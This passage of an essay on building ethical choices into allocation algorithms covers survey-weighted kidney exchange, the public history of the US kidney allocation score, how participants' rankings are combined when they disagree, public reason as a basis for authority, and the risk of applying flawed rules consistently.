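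In simulations of five years of matching, the standard software matched about 62% of patients of every kind. With the survey scores, the most favoured kind got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured, while the overall rate hardly changed. Almost all the difference occurred among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed the results very little.

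Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights. A real exchange would have to consider more than two ages, get medical advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and involve patients, donors and surgeons. The study shows that turning survey answers into priorities is technically easy, which may be a reason for caution.

### The public making of the American kidney score

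A separate national system handles kidneys from people who have died, using a score to rank the patients waiting for each organ. Public argument among patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates has changed it over more than a decade. The scholar David Robinson describes this history in *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation).

The tradition of giving laypeople a say in ethical decisions began in Seattle. Around 1960 the doctor Belding Scribner found a way to keep people with kidney failure alive on dialysis indefinitely, but he had far more patients than his four machines could treat. He thought doctors were experts in medicine but not in ethics, so a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker chose whom to treat. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson describes the backlash when the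 public found out. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured male breadwinners with families. It shut down, but the idea that laypeople should have a say survived.

In 2003 the organisation that runs the transplant system began to rewrite its score. The early plan was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Many doctors liked this because it counted every year of life equally. People at public meetings objected that it would shut out many older patients. It would also penalise people whose poor medical care had left them in worse health, and Robinson points out that kidney failure is three or four times as common among African Americans as among white Americans.

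According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the next plan reserved the youngest 20% of kidneys for the youngest 20% of patients and matched the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. One patient with an inherited kidney disease protested that good habits had made their own kidneys last longer, and that the plan would move them down the queue as a result. The federal government argued that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act.

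A compromise took effect in December 2014. In the interview, Robinson says that the youngest and healthiest organs go to the youngest and healthiest recipients, and that everyone on the list has a chance of getting some organ. According to Stanford HAI's report of an earlier talk by Robinson, however, waiting time replaced age-matching for the youngest organs. Nobody got exactly what they wanted, but Robinson admires the compromise as one that people could accept until they improved it.

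This is the only one of the three cases in which public objections demonstrably changed a rule that went into use. The process still had limits that a better formula wouldn't remove. The score ranks people who are already on the waiting list, and transplant centres keep some patients off the list because poor results could get a centre shut down. Robinson worries that a careful debate about an algorithm can distract people from problems like this. The experts who explain technical material in plain language also gain power over what everyone else discusses.

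The debate has since started again. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules, has been designing a score that combines all its criteria into a single number. Members of the public rated the priorities in an exercise, and Larkin's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (2022) breaks down their answers by demographic group. The network's committees used that feedback to set initial weights, ran simulations, and then worked with researchers at MIT to optimise the policy (OPTN, 2025). A public commenter in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) remarked that the new system closely resembled the life-years plan the community had already rejected. One comment is weak evidence, but a long optimisation after the public has rated the priorities gives experts many chances to change the result.

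### When the participants disagree

People who take part in these exercises often disagree, and a method that combines their views can leave some of them with no influence on the result. Suppose ten people rank three recipients for a food donation. Seven care about distance and rank them A, B, C. Three care about poverty and rank them C, B, A. Under the points system used in Pittsburgh, A gets 14 points, B gets 10 and C gets 6. If every donation looks like this, the three people who care about poverty never affect who gets the food.

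The points system doesn't always favour the majority. If six people rank the recipients A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, then A gets 12 points and B gets 14. B wins even though six of the ten put A first, because the other four put A last. A minority can therefore block an option it strongly dislikes if there is an alternative most people find acceptable.

The kidney survey treated minority views worse. It made everyone choose one patient from each pair, so people who thought age irrelevant had no way to say so. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents prefer the younger patient and the other 30 think age shouldn't matter and pick at random. About 85 choices then go to the younger patient. The matching depends mostly on the order of the scores, so it favours younger patients almost as if all 100 people had preferred them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment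 to argue that participation based on individual preferences may inhibit progress towards social justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation. Adding an answer such as "toss a coin" to the kidney survey would have been an easy first step.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the related argument that training language models on average human preferences smooths over legitimate differences between people. Language models can at least give different users different answers, but a kidney can go to only one patient, so each allocation must go against some people's views, whatever the method.

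But a model needn't overrule the same views every time. In the food example, the charity could let the minority's ranking decide three donations in every ten. This works for food because there are many donations and nobody has a right to a particular one. It is much less attractive for credit, because the lender would judge three applicants in ten by a different standard from everyone else.

Designers can also protect some claims by keeping them out of the vote. Freedman and colleagues did this in effect when they put the number of transplants ahead of any preference about patients, so a majority could not give up two transplants for one that went to a patient it preferred. They also point out that leaving race out of the descriptions prevents the software from learning racial preferences directly, though subtler bias can remain. But people will also disagree about which claims deserve this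 protection.

Discussion can also change people's views before anyone counts them. When the Pittsburgh staff saw the volunteers' models, one was surprised that many volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. The volunteer who disagreed with the staff still called the collective algorithm fair, but said she trusted the organisation less after learning what its staff valued. Her loss of trust is hard to count as a failure, because what she had learned was true.

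### Who has the authority to decide

Most of the online workers surveyed wanted a kidney policy to consider age, but the federal government objected on legal grounds to a real policy that did so too explicitly. A decision-maker facing this conflict needs to know whose judgement should prevail, and why.

A lender's ownership of the money is a good reason to let it decide how much risk to take, but a weaker one to let it decide which facts may fairly count against an applicant. The argument from ownership is weaker still for a transplant system. Congress made donated organs a national resource that nobody may sell, so no hospital can claim to own them.

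The law binds competitors too, so a scrupulous lender doesn't lose business to an unscrupulous one. But the law can change with an election, as American lenders have recently seen, and legislators can't foresee every model. Binns argues that making organisations justify each system adds a useful check, because it forces them to state their goals and limits in advance.

Consent to being scored by a model is weaker than it looks. An applicant agrees to a credit check by applying, but if every lender uses a similar score, she can't realistically refuse. A patient with failing kidneys has even less choice, since about a fifth of people on dialysis die within the first year.

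Robinson defends democratic procedure by arguing that people who must live under a rule should have a say in setting it. California's voters had a direct say when they ranked the factors in car insurance. Most participation gives people much less say. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors, found that most projects consult people about particular settings but don't let them make the key design decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the welfare model, but the city went ahead with a pilot. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results may tire people of taking part.

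Binns starts from a conflict that none of these grounds fully resolves, in which a bank explains its model to a refused customer who rejects the standards behind the explanation. Accountability means little if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, one person with unusual views can veto a good model. Binns's answer is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that rules must be justifiable by principles all reasonable people can accept. A bank could appeal to equality of opportunity, for example, but not to a contested belief such as divine providence.

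The same test limits what customers can demand. If landlords used to favour one religious group and a new scoring system stops doing so, members of that group may find it harder to get a flat. Under public reason they have no valid complaint, because membership of a religion isn't an acceptable reason for favourable treatment.

Gabriel takes a similar approach to artificial intelligence in general, and argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, not to discover which principles are true. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, want algorithms to help people understand why a decision is correct, and consider this more valuable than transparency about how the algorithm works. Such an explanation would be more useful to a refused applicant than a list of coefficients, but it requires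 a standard of correctness, which is often what the applicant disputes.

Public reason also can't settle every case, because it often permits more than one answer. Reasonable people can defend either equal error rates or calibration, and a court usually can't have both. Asking whether a constraint can be justified to those affected seems a good way to rule some out, but a poor way to choose among the rest. That choice requires a procedure with a definite result, such as a vote, a statute or a decision by an official who can lose office over it. The case for letting a lender choose alone is strongest for details that mainly affect its own profits.

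### When the ethics is mistaken

A rule can be legal, win a vote and seem reasonable to nearly everyone but still be wrong, because a whole society can share a prejudice. The Seattle committee apparently thought that breadwinners with families had a better claim to live. One critic wrote that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". If the committee had turned its preference into a constraint, hospitals across the country could have applied it consistently and impartially, and many more single people would have died.

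The race term in the old kidney equation was a medical rule, not an ethical constraint, but it illustrates the danger of applying a flawed rule consistently. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the term raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16% to 18% and so delayed their treatment. Laboratories applied the term consistently, and a laboratory that sometimes forgot it would have served some Black patients better.

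People who apply a bad rule sometimes soften it, as Virginia's judges did when they showed leniency to young offenders with high risk scores. A hard constraint prevents this. A lender that doubts its own ethics might therefore prefer a penalty, which lets the model break the rule when following it would reduce accuracy too much. But the model then breaks the rule to gain accuracy, not because someone has made a better moral argument. If the lender's records come from prejudiced loan officers, the model may break the rule in exactly the cases where the rule was right.

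A written rule is at least easier to find and correct than a private belief. Critics could point to the race term because it was a number in a published formula, whereas a doctor who privately assumed that Black patients had healthier kidneys than their tests suggested would have left no record. The race term still stayed in the 2009 equation for twelve years. After its removal, the transplant network gave affected patients credit for the waiting time they had lost.
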